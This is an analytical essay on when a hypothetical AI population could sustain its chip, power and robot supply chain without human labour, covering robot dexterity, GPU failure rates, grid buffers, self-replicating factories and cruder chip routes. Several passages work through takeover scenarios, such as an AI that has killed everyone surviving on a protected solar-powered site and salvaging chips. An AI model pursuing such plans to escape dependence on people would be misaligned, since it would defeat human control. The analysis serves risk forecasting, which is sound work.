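The jobs that still need people look much the same in all six stages. Mechanics repair the equipment, crews build and connect it, and somebody has to move things the last few metres. The weakest link may therefore be a kind of task found in every stage, rather than a single stage. If so, the stages will probably stop needing people at about the same time, because robots that could repair almost anything would help all six. Until such robots exist, even the most automated stage will still need people.

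### Four kinds of shared work

Repair is the clearest case of work that every stage shares, partly because some equipment serves every stage. Remote-controlled mines, power grids and fabs all send data over fibre-optic cables. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed the people who climb poles to replace these cables and crawl through tight spaces to connect them. Each break is in a different place, and a robot has to get there to fix it.

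Transport connects the stages. Software can hold a cargo ship on course, and on many ships the engine room runs unattended overnight. But a typical ocean-going ship still carries about 20 people, who tie it up in port and repair faults at sea, such as a broken fuel pump. Driverless mines in Australia would be of little use to steelworks in China if nobody could make those repairs on the ships carrying the ore.

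In construction, machines often do the most precise step and people do the rest. For example, fabs and chemical plants need long runs of very clean steel tubing. A small motorised head can travel around a joint and weld it more evenly than a person could, but a pipefitter first has to cut the tubes, line them up in a crowded ceiling and clamp the head in place.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people practise but have not written down. The United States lost some of this knowledge after it stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more Fogbank, few records survived and most of the staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product came out wrong. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern methods removed. The original workers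 had never known that the impurity mattered. Recovering the process took years, but the engineers managed it by experiment.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) also divides the problem by kind of work. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including repair, spare parts, moving materials and self-replication. It estimates that complete independence could take more than a century. This is weak evidence, because the estimate comes from asking language models to rate each technology's difficulty on a five-point scale, and the highest point was defined in advance as possibly over a century.

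### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They differ mainly because they disagree about how long people will be needed for this shared work. Lee gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving.

Lee expects specialised machines to stay cheaper than humanoid robots for most jobs. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of a task if a person puts the box of parts beside it, so a factory has little reason to buy a robot that can fetch the box itself. Machines would do 95 to 99 per cent of each job, and the people who did the rest could not all live in one place. If a factory needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machines get stuck.

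Cotra expects general-purpose robots to close many of these gaps together. She compares physical work with office work, where programmers first automated tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time. Developers later trained language models on a very broad range of text, and the models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. If robots learn in a similar way, they could also take over jobs in supplier industries that are too small for anyone to build robots specifically for them.

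Lee's argument about cost predicts well what employers will buy while they can hire people, but it doesn't show that machines couldn't do the last 1 per cent. Under Cotra's test, though, a capable robot would not help if nobody bought it. Her forecast depends on both a capable robot and a reason to build a great many of them.

#### Hands

Lee thinks the bodies of today's robots are inadequate, especially the hands. Cotra thinks their software is the bigger problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars.

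Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has made jointed fingers tough, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks also objects that companies such as Figure and Tesla train their robots on video of people's hands, which shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press. He puts the number of light-touch receptors in a human hand at 17,000 (Fortune, 2025).

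Brooks argues that machine learning mastered speech and images using data that engineers had already prepared well. This is his answer to the usual objection that it only needed enough data. Speech software learns from sound that has been cut into short frames and split into frequency bands, using methods that came out of decades of work on telephones. Robotics has no comparable way of recording touch. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but his argument does not depend on it.

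Newer results count against the strongest form of his claim. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. So such data can teach a robot a lot. However, the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Brooks quotes another roboticist, Benjie Holson, who explains that towels are easy because folding them takes little force, needs no sense of touch and tolerates errors of 1 to 3 centimetres. Fitting a vacuum seal in an etching machine allows much less error.

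Companies are also adding touch sensors. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), AgiBot's newest hand can sense touch over its whole surface. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes a 1X hand with pressure-sensitive skin. Neither claim shows that the robots can use the data from these sensors.

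杨 (2026), in *具身智能还差一“手”*, interviewed several Chinese makers of robot hands and calls the hand the shortest plank in the barrel, a Chinese image for the weakest link. Several of the makers expect better touch sensing to be the decisive advance of the next three to five years. Zhou Chen, who runs one of the companies, thinks robot hands would not be widely used even if they were free, because the software to control them isn't good enough. His view supports Cotra's, though he also says that touch sensing and the software that uses it are hard to separate. A robot's hand need not feel things as a human hand does, but the difficulty is in transferring a human skill to a hand that senses differently.

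Robots' poor hands might matter less if people redesigned the equipment. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. A new fab could have lids and connectors that robots can easily handle, but existing power lines and mines would be much harder to change.

#### Durability and factory performance

Lee points out that a human body can work for 10 to 30 years, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out is not worth buying.

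Reliable figures for a humanoid's working life are scarce. IIoT World (2026) reports that AgiBot's G2 robot worked on an electronics line for 140 hours without a break and succeeded at 99.9 per cent of its tasks, but 140 hours is less than six days. Agility Robotics' Digit robots have together worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, roughly one human career at 2,000 hours a year, but a fleet total is weak evidence of how long any one robot lasts.

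Short factory trials have gone well when the task was narrow. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or about one every 13 seconds. In another, robots separated pieces of fabric correctly 97 per cent of the time, but only for one type of fabric and one product. These are company figures. Lou Lingtong, who manages the company behind the fabric robots, says the robots do individual steps well but cannot run a whole production line without people.

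Small error rates matter more when nobody is there to correct them. A robot that does one task every 13 seconds and succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time still fails about every three and a half hours. Even for a staffed factory, IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* puts the downtime from 99 per cent reliability at about five hours a month, which can be very expensive. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases a decade ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent, which meant removing 99 of every 100 remaining failures.

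Speed is less of an obstacle. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese company UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and that it hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027. Three of these robots could replace one worker. But a person has to change the Walker's hands when it switches between some tasks, and adding more Walkers doesn't solve that unless one of them can change the hands.

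#### Scale

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the year.

Few of these robots do factory work. By Counterpoint's count for the first half, more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and producing training data, 13 per cent into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses and logistics. Another count, in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), gives 19,100 robots for the same six months and puts more than 70 per cent in "industrial and commercial" uses. The two firms may classify robots differently, since a robot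 rented out to dance at a shopping centre could count as commercial. According to Counterpoint's later report, factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Production could nevertheless grow quickly. If it doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, companies would have built 100 million humanoids in total by 2036. The firm behind the rival count expects about 60,000 this year and half a million a year by 2030, or growth of about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2039, though many of the early robots would have worn out by then.

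These dates are not far from Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more. But Lee starts counting only when somebody has a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, and he thinks no company is close. Cotra thinks better software could make the robots already in production much more useful. It is also unclear how many robots an AI population would need.

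#### The robots' own supply chain

Robots that replaced human workers would need replacing too. A humanoid contains motors, gears, bearings, batteries, cameras and chips. Its motors usually use rare-earth magnets. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. AgiBot said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that supply chains and long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges from building a prototype.

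Robots could do some of this work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on the production lines that build them. But a robot workforce can sustain itself only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to replace it. Suppose a new robot takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining and the parts. A robot that lasts 10,000 hours leaves 8,000 hours for maintaining everything else. One that lasts 1,500 hours can't produce its own replacement, so the workforce shrinks whatever its initial size.

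#### Unwritten knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings one machine needs to avoid one particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AI on those workers' jobs, because automating them would be profitable. Or AI might have become so good at learning that it could start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by experiment. Lee doubts the profit motive, since most routine fab work is already automated and replacing the remaining staff might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra answers that TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects from AI companies, so there will be strong pressure to build more fabs. Clara Collier, the moderator,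 points out that Americans bring up a shortage of trained workers whenever they discuss bringing chipmaking home.

Fogbank gives each of them some support. None of the workers had the missing knowledge, so watching them would not have captured it, and experiments did recover it. But the engineers who ran those experiments had working laboratories and a power supply that other people maintained. An AI that began its experiments after everyone had died would have to finish them before its equipment failed. Cotra's forecast is therefore much more plausible if AI learns these jobs while people are still doing them.

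### Every input has inputs

Even a complete list of tasks in the six stages would leave out the industries that supply those stages. For example, a driverless mining truck needs large tyres containing a lot of natural rubber, which withstands heat and tearing well. Workers, mainly in South-East Asia, collect this rubber by cutting the bark of each tree with a knife. A fully automated mine could therefore still depend on manual labour elsewhere.

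Economists trace such connections with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If every industry spends half its revenue on supplies, 100 dollars of chips requires 50 dollars of direct supplies, 25 dollars of supplies for those suppliers, and so on. Ten rounds back, the amount is about 10 cents. An economist measuring cost can safely stop there, but someone looking for the weakest link has to keep going, because a 10-cent input may have no substitute.

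It is better to draw the boundary anywhere, list everything that enters from outside, and ask whether people had to make any of it. Engineers who design self-copying machines use the term *closure* for the share of a system's needs that it can supply itself.

#### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a robotic factory for the Moon. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a seed of about 100 tonnes that would use lunar soil and sunlight to build a copy of itself in about a year. The group asked whether such a factory could supply its own matter, energy and information. It also asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it needed, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. An AI population that made chips more slowly than they wore out would fail the last test.

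The group also discussed systems that would make 90 to 96 per cent of their own mass and import the rest, including microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings. It called these imports vitamin parts, because a body needs vitamins only in small amounts but cannot make them. A 100-tonne factory that made 96 per cent of its own mass would need only 4 tonnes launched from Earth for each copy, but it could not finish any copies if the deliveries stopped.

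RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, is a working example of partial closure. It prints its own plastic parts, which make up about half of its components, not counting nuts and bolts. It cannot print its motors or chips, and a person has to assemble each new printer. It spread widely because people could buy the other parts cheaply, which shows how useful partial closure can be when somebody else supplies the rest.

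#### Why the last few per cent are hardest

Designers begin with the parts that are easiest to make, so the last parts are difficult and tend to need special equipment. A printer's controller chip weighs a few grams, but making it requires a fab, which contains far more kinds of parts than the printer does.

Adding equipment can even reduce closure. Suppose a workshop contains 100 kinds of part and can make 95 of them. It buys a machine that makes the missing five, but this machine contains 40 new kinds of part, and the workshop can make only 30 of those. The workshop now makes 130 of its 140 kinds, so its closure has fallen from 95 to 93 per cent, and it lacks ten kinds instead of five. To reach full closure, the workshop eventually has to find machines that can be made from parts it already produces.

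In a 2013 plan for lunar industry, the physicist Philip Metzger and three NASA colleagues proposed doing this in stages. People on Earth would first operate simple machines on the Moon by remote control and send them electronics. Each generation of machines would build more of the next, first with crude materials and later with better ones, until the industry could make its own chips and run itself. The team estimated that this would take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth. Those figures come from modelling a system nobody has built, but the plan would not require solving the hardest parts at the start.

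AI on Earth would start from a much better position than a lunar factory, because the world economy already makes every part it uses, including chips, motors and the machines that make them. It cannot yet do so without human labour, so for AI the last few per cent are mostly tasks rather than parts. They are hard for a similar reason. Companies automate the easy tasks first, and every robot that takes over a task creates new repair work.

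The boundary also depends on whether the chain still needs any people. As long as the grid needs even one repair crew, the chain includes the farms, clean water and medicine that keep the crew alive, and some way of training their successors. Once machines could do the last crew's work, the chain would no longer need any of these, so the chain that AI depends on might shrink slowly for years and then lose whole industries at once.

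## The objection from stockpiles

An AI would not need machines to run every stage on the day people were gone. Data centres would still contain working chips, warehouses would hold spare parts, and power plants would have water behind their dams and coal in their yards. The AI could live off these stocks while it automated the rest of the chain. Steven Byrnes accused AI Impacts of overlooking this kind of partial mitigation.

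### The buffer condition

Each stage *i* has a buffer, bᵢ, which is how long the rest of the chain could run on stocks and existing equipment after that stage stopped. Let aᵢ be the time the AI would need to automate the stage with nobody to help. The plan can work only if:

bᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every stage *i*

A stage that already runs without people has an aᵢ of zero, so it always passes. Toolmaking could pass even if machines did very little of the work today. For example, if fabs could keep using their current scanners for 20 more years, the AI could spend 15 years learning to build new ones.

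The plan can fail even if every stage passes. Suppose two stages each have a buffer of four years and would each take three years to automate. If the AI has only enough robots to work on one stage at a time, it finishes the second after six years, two years after that stage's buffer runs out.

Electricity imposes a stricter limit, because robots, factories and the AI itself stop without it. Until the AI can keep its own power on, the usable buffer of any other stage is the smaller of bᵢ and the power supply's buffer. For example, an AI with ten years of spare chips but only two weeks of power could run for only two weeks.

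### How long chips last

Some estimates of how long a graphics processor (GPU) lasts are well below the five to seven years in AI Impacts. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that critics of AI companies' accounting expected two or three years, while the chip designer Nvidia defended four to six.

That dispute is partly about how long a chip is worth running, which can be much shorter than how long it works. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times the work. A company short of electricity might therefore replace working A100s with B100s, but an AI that couldn't get any B100s would keep its A100s running.

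Goedecke traces the claim that GPUs last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google architect, probably speaking in a paid interview. He counters with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, though Nvidia introduced that chip only in 2020.

#### Failures in large clusters

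The most widely cited failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 per cent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory, in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, the number of these faults in a year would equal about 9 per cent of the number of GPUs.

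TrendForce, citing another report, gave this 9 per cent as an annual failure rate, and SpaceDaily later presented it as Meta's own finding. But Meta counted interruptions, and a GPU that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Many errors required somebody to reset the GPU or reboot its server, but the average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. One memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was watching for it. An AI could watch for errors constantly and do most resets over the network.

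Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* divides Meta's total running time by all 419 interruptions and gets one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years for a single GPU. This matches the AI Impacts figure only by coincidence, since the interruptions include network and software faults. At this rate, a server with eight GPUs has a fault about every nine months, so being able to restart servers matters a lot. If each fault disabled the whole server for good, half the servers would be out of use in six months.

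Newer studies give mixed evidence. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day during training on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. If each server held eight GPUs, there were about 3 faults a year in the processors and their main memory for every 100 GPUs. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the study counts some GPU faults as faults in the connection to the rest of the server.

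*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, or about 22 per cent a year. With so few events, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 36 per cent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience, in which hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Failures that need the vendor are the most serious for an AI on its own, because there would be no vendor to repair them.

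#### Attrition

If a constant share *f* of the chips fails permanently each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − f)ᵗ. At 9 per cent, half remain after ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.91, or about 7.3 years. The table treats all the rates above as permanent losses, which makes them pessimistic.

| Lost each year | Half remain after | A tenth remain after |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 76 years |
| 9% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
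| 22% | 2.8 years | 9 years |
| 46% (5% a month) | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

Real failure rates change over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold, and predicts that newer and more complex hardware will fail more often. Chips can also wear out together. Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, had more than 18,000 GPUs. In 2016 they began to fail because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, according to the laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. A large stockpile gives little protection against a fault like this if every spare contains the same resistor.

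Estimates of GPU lifespan based on Titan's record vary widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware fails at a rate of 0.3 a year, because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, about 60 per cent would fail within three years. But Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, count only 4,220 failures among 19,319 of the older GPUs, or 22 per cent; the rest were still working when their records ended. Goedecke interprets the survival curves as showing that over 95 per cent of GPUs in the best-cooled third of the machine lasted three years.

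Oak Ridge found that GPUs that ran hotter and worked harder failed sooner, so an AI could make its stock last longer by cooling the chips well and using them less. If it needed 20 years to rebuild the chain, it would still have about 15 per cent of its chips at the end if it lost 9 per cent a year, or 54 per cent if it lost 3 per cent a year. Running fewer copies of itself would slow its work but not stop it. The five to seven years in AI Impacts is therefore a poor estimate of when an AI would run out of chips.

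### Project Natick

Microsoft's sealed undersea data centre suggests that some failures in ordinary data centres come from the air and the people who work there. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the vessel was 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, and its 12 racks drew 240 kilowatts. Microsoft designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance and hoped that later versions might run for ten.

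Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 underwater servers failed in just over two years (Microsoft lists 864), compared with eight of 135 in a normal data centre. The annual failure rates were about 0.3 per cent underwater and 2.8 per cent on land. The eightfold difference is a rough estimate because there were only 14 failures, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

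Titan's history supports Microsoft's suspicion that the nitrogen in the vessel helped by reducing corrosion. The supercomputer's resistors failed because sulphur compounds in the air had turned silver in them into silver sulphide. A vessel full of clean nitrogen would probably have prevented that.

The result may not carry over to AI hardware, which runs much hotter. Each Natick server used less than 300 watts on average, while a single H100, the GPU in Meta's cluster, can draw 700. Sealing the chips also doesn't protect the power supply.

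### How long the power would stay on

Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms, estimated how long North America's electricity would last with nobody at work. The occasion was a reader's joke question to The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, some time after the blackout of August 2003. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, gives these times for different kinds of plant:

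| Plant | Likely time untended | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | coal runs low and alarms go unanswered |
| Gas | 1–3 days | the pipeline loses pressure |
| Nuclear | a few days to a week | a fault or required check needs an operator |
| Hydro | days or weeks | equipment fails |

The grid would fail sooner than many of its plants. Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and a loss of power almost everywhere within 24. In the 2003 blackout, more than 265 power plants shut down within hours despite operators' efforts to prevent it. Operators had to isolate an area of western New York from the failing grid to keep nearly 6,000 megawatts running there, which later helped restart the rest of the grid.

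These are one engineer's guesses, and the grid has changed since they were made. Coal produced about half of US electricity then and produces roughly a sixth now, while gas has become the largest source. The shift to gas might add a day or two to the estimates, because gas plants outlast coal plants by about that much. Backup generators would not add much more, because most run for one or two days without refuelling and basic maintenance, according to National Geographic.

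A bigger problem with applying the estimates to AI is that they assume nobody is in the control room. An AI with access to the controls could answer alarms, disconnect customers who were no longer there, and isolate the most reliable plants before the grid failed. Una also considered a slower disaster in which human operators had time to take these steps. Nuclear plants could then run for perhaps a year or more before they needed refuelling. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, which they could stretch to six months or more at lower output. Hydro plants could run until an essential part wore out.

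So capable software could extend the buffer from about a day to months, and perhaps to years near a good dam. Without robots able to do the repairs, it still could not mend a fallen power line or replace a failed pump. A single storm could end the buffer early for any data centre that depended on a long power line.

An outage would also make the remaining work harder. After a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, its staff needed more than a month to restore normal production, even though they had power, spare parts and suppliers again within days. Restarting a fab after several years without power would be a much bigger job for an AI than taking over from the staff when they left, so aᵢ can rise while bᵢ runs down.

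### A small protected site

In online arguments about AI risk, some commenters claim that an AI that killed everyone would have no time to build anything, because the grid would collapse within days and most generators would break within weeks or months. Others reply that the AI wouldn't need the grid. They imagine one brilliant AI running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy of the AI. One commenter who had doubted that the AI could build anything noticed that it had its own solar power, and conceded that it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

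He was right to concede the point about power. A site like Natick needs 240 kilowatts around the clock. If solar panels average 20 per cent of their rated output, 1.2 megawatts of panels would supply that, with batteries to cover nights and cloudy weather. Solar farms of this size are common. Panels can last 30 years, and the AI could store spare batteries and inverters, which wear out sooner. Many solar systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, but an AI that prepared for this could have equipment installed that keeps running.

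The optimists' case is weaker on the other two parts. A single chip may not be enough, because the largest models today run on many chips at once. The robots would have to repair each other, scavenge parts and eventually run mines and fabs, which no existing robot can do. A robot that lasts 10,000 working hours would wear out in about 14 months if it worked day and night, so the AI would have to learn to rebuild its robots in that time or start with enough spares to work in shifts.

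A small site might last ten years instead of ten days, but it also has a small workforce, and a few hundred robots would need much longer than a few million to restart an industry spread over several continents. They would not need to match today's output, and the AI might use simpler replacement hardware. Still, the small site is enough only if its robots can multiply faster than they wear out, in which case the collapse of the grid would delay the AI without stopping it. Otherwise, the AI would stop running when its other equipment failed, even with a perfect power supply.

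### Buffer against time needed

When stages have stockpiles, the weakest link is the stage with the smallest margin, bᵢ − aᵢ, which may not be the least automated one. Suppose toolmaking would take 15 years to automate and has a buffer of 20 years, while power would take two years and has a buffer of six months. Toolmaking is much further from running without people, but its buffer would last five years longer than needed. The buffer for power would run out 18 months before automation was complete, causing the whole plan to fail.

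An AI could close that gap with better repair robots, or by arranging in advance for a protected site with two years of power. The second option requires no progress in automation, so an observer who asked only whether machines can run a stage today would miss it. The observer would have to compare how long the stocks would last with how long automation would take. Failure records and fuel stocks make it possible to estimate the first at least roughly. Automation time is much harder to estimate, because nobody has yet seen robots take over any stage of the chain without human help.

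## The objection from substitution

Companies designed today's AI production chain to make computation cheaply, and they could hire people for the difficult jobs. An AI working on its own would have other priorities, and could accept slow chips, wasteful factories and high electricity use to avoid the stages that are hardest to run without people. A stage is a necessary link only if every feasible route to working computers passes through it. For example, making the newest chips requires extreme-ultraviolet scanners, but AI can also run on chips made without them.

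### The earliest route

Each route, meaning one complete way of producing and powering computation, still has a weakest link. If tᵢ is the number of years until stage *i* can run without people, a route can do without them once its latest stage can. AI can do without them once any one route can:

T = min over routes of (max over stages of tᵢ)

Suppose there are two routes with four stages each:

| Route | Materials | Power | Chip factories | Toolmakers | Whole route |
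|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge | 4 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Cruder | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

T is 9 years, but a forecaster who considered only the leading-edge route would have said 15. Cutting the time for that route's toolmakers from 15 years to 10 would not change T, because the cruder route would still be ready first. A stage that both routes share has more influence on T. If both also needed repair robots that were 12 years away, T would rise to 12.

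A route is feasible only if it can replace chips as fast as they wear out and the AI can run on the replacements.

A route that needs more stages is less likely to be ready in time, but having a second route raises the chance that at least one will be. If each of six stages independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready within ten years, the whole route has only a 53 per cent chance. If two independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will be ready. Real routes share many stages and would use the same kinds of robot, so a second route would raise the chance by less than this. Even so, forecasters may expect independence too early if they overlook a stage, or too late if they overlook a route.

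### Older generations of chips

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a number of nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on chips made with a 12-nanometre process, and Nvidia's A100 chip used a 7-nanometre one. Both processes used deep-ultraviolet scanners, which are simpler than extreme-ultraviolet scanners and which other companies besides ASML make. An AI that went back to such chips would no longer need extreme-ultraviolet scanners, the most complicated machines in the supply chain, but it would still need toolmakers.

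The loss of speed may be modest. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip design, estimates that moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times. In its analysis, a language model spends 64 per cent of its running time on arithmetic, 26 per cent waiting for memory bandwidth and 10 per cent on other delays. Denser transistors make the arithmetic about 14.5 times faster but do not increase memory bandwidth, which limits the overall gain. The article also claims that a specialised 12-nanometre chip could outperform the A100 and its successor, the H100, but it bases this claim on a model of a chip that nobody has built. The older transistors would also use more than twice as much power.

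*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the same AI task costs tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. This is much higher than 2.9 times, but the two figures are compatible because CSET's range includes chips not designed for AI, while the 2.9 figure is for one design at two transistor sizes. An AI that kept a good design and gave up only the smallest transistors would face a cost increase closer to the lower figure.

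China is already trying a route like this. Export controls prevent SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, from buying extreme-ultraviolet scanners, so SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with deep-ultraviolet scanners instead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, and that the 1.5 million chips Huawei will produce in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

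Doing without the scanner makes other stages harder. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, and Huawei has to pack more silicon into each chip. According to SemiAnalysis, each such step adds cost and risk. The biggest shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. *Defying Moore* assumes the older chip's memory is as fast as the newer one's, so its estimate leaves out this bottleneck.

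TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that SMIC's process works for phone chips but would yield too few good data-centre chips to be viable. Huawei seems to have reduced this problem by shrinking each piece of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. If defects fell at random and averaged one per 400 square millimetres, about 37 per cent of the smaller pieces would be free of defects, compared with 19 per cent of the larger ones. A company has to pay for the chips it rejects, but an AI with no competitors could throw most of its chips away if it had enough wafers and power.

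The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projects that they will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The gap matters a great deal to a country competing with the United States, but an AI population would need only enough chips to sustain itself. Huawei's experience is good evidence that cruder methods can produce useful AI chips. It is weaker evidence that the chips can be made independently, because Huawei has relied on stockpiled foreign memory, SMIC prints chips with imported scanners, and people work at every stage.

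Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who criticised the AI Impacts post, suggests electron-beam lithography as an even simpler route. This technique draws a circuit directly with a beam of electrons. Byrnes argues that it gives finer detail than extreme-ultraviolet light and that the machines are far easier to build. They are also extremely slow, but an AI might compensate by filling square kilometres of warehouse with millions of them, which no company would do.

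If one machine took ten days to draw one layer on one wafer, matching a scanner that exposes 160 wafers an hour would take about 38,000 machines. An AI population might need only a small fraction of that output, and robots could learn from building thousands of identical machines. But each machine would need a vacuum system, precise moving parts and control chips. The fab would still need its other equipment, since electron beams replace only the step that prints the pattern.

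### Salvaged chips

Salvage would let an AI do without mines, refineries, chip factories and toolmakers until the salvaged chips wore out. It is therefore only a temporary source of chips, but it could give the AI time to build a lasting one.

Byrnes thinks an AI could find decent graphics processors in every house on a street, and hundreds of millions more in large data centres. The second figure looks much too high, since Epoch AI puts Nvidia's sales of AI chips at 4.5 million in 2025 and about 5.9 million in 2026. But even ten million chips could support a large workforce if each ran an AI as capable as a person.

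Most of the useful stock of chips would be recent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than a year old would hold about 60 per cent of all computing power ever sold. Very old chips would add little, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016.

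Salvage also adds work that hardly exists today. Robots would have to break into buildings, remove and test chips, carry them away, and connect them to new power and cooling. A gaming card from a house fits into an ordinary computer, but a data-centre processor usually sits on a board built for one kind of server. It would therefore often be easier to bring power to the data centre than to take the chips out.

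### Smaller models

Making models smaller reduces how much each stage has to produce, though every stage is still needed. Model size also determines how many robots an AI could control with a salvaged stock of chips. Byrnes expects that a single chip, or less, could run an AI that thinks as well as a person. He notes that some people seem to believe each remotely controlled robot would need 10,000 chips. The 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold in 2025 would be enough to control 4.5 million robots at one chip each, but only 450 at 10,000 chips each.

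Recent progress is closer to Byrnes's expectation. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing less than 2,500 dollars could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. If that trend continued, the first AI able to run the whole chain might need a data centre, but an equally capable one could run on a single card a year or two later. Somebody, or the AI itself, would first have to train the smaller model, which still takes a lot of computing power.

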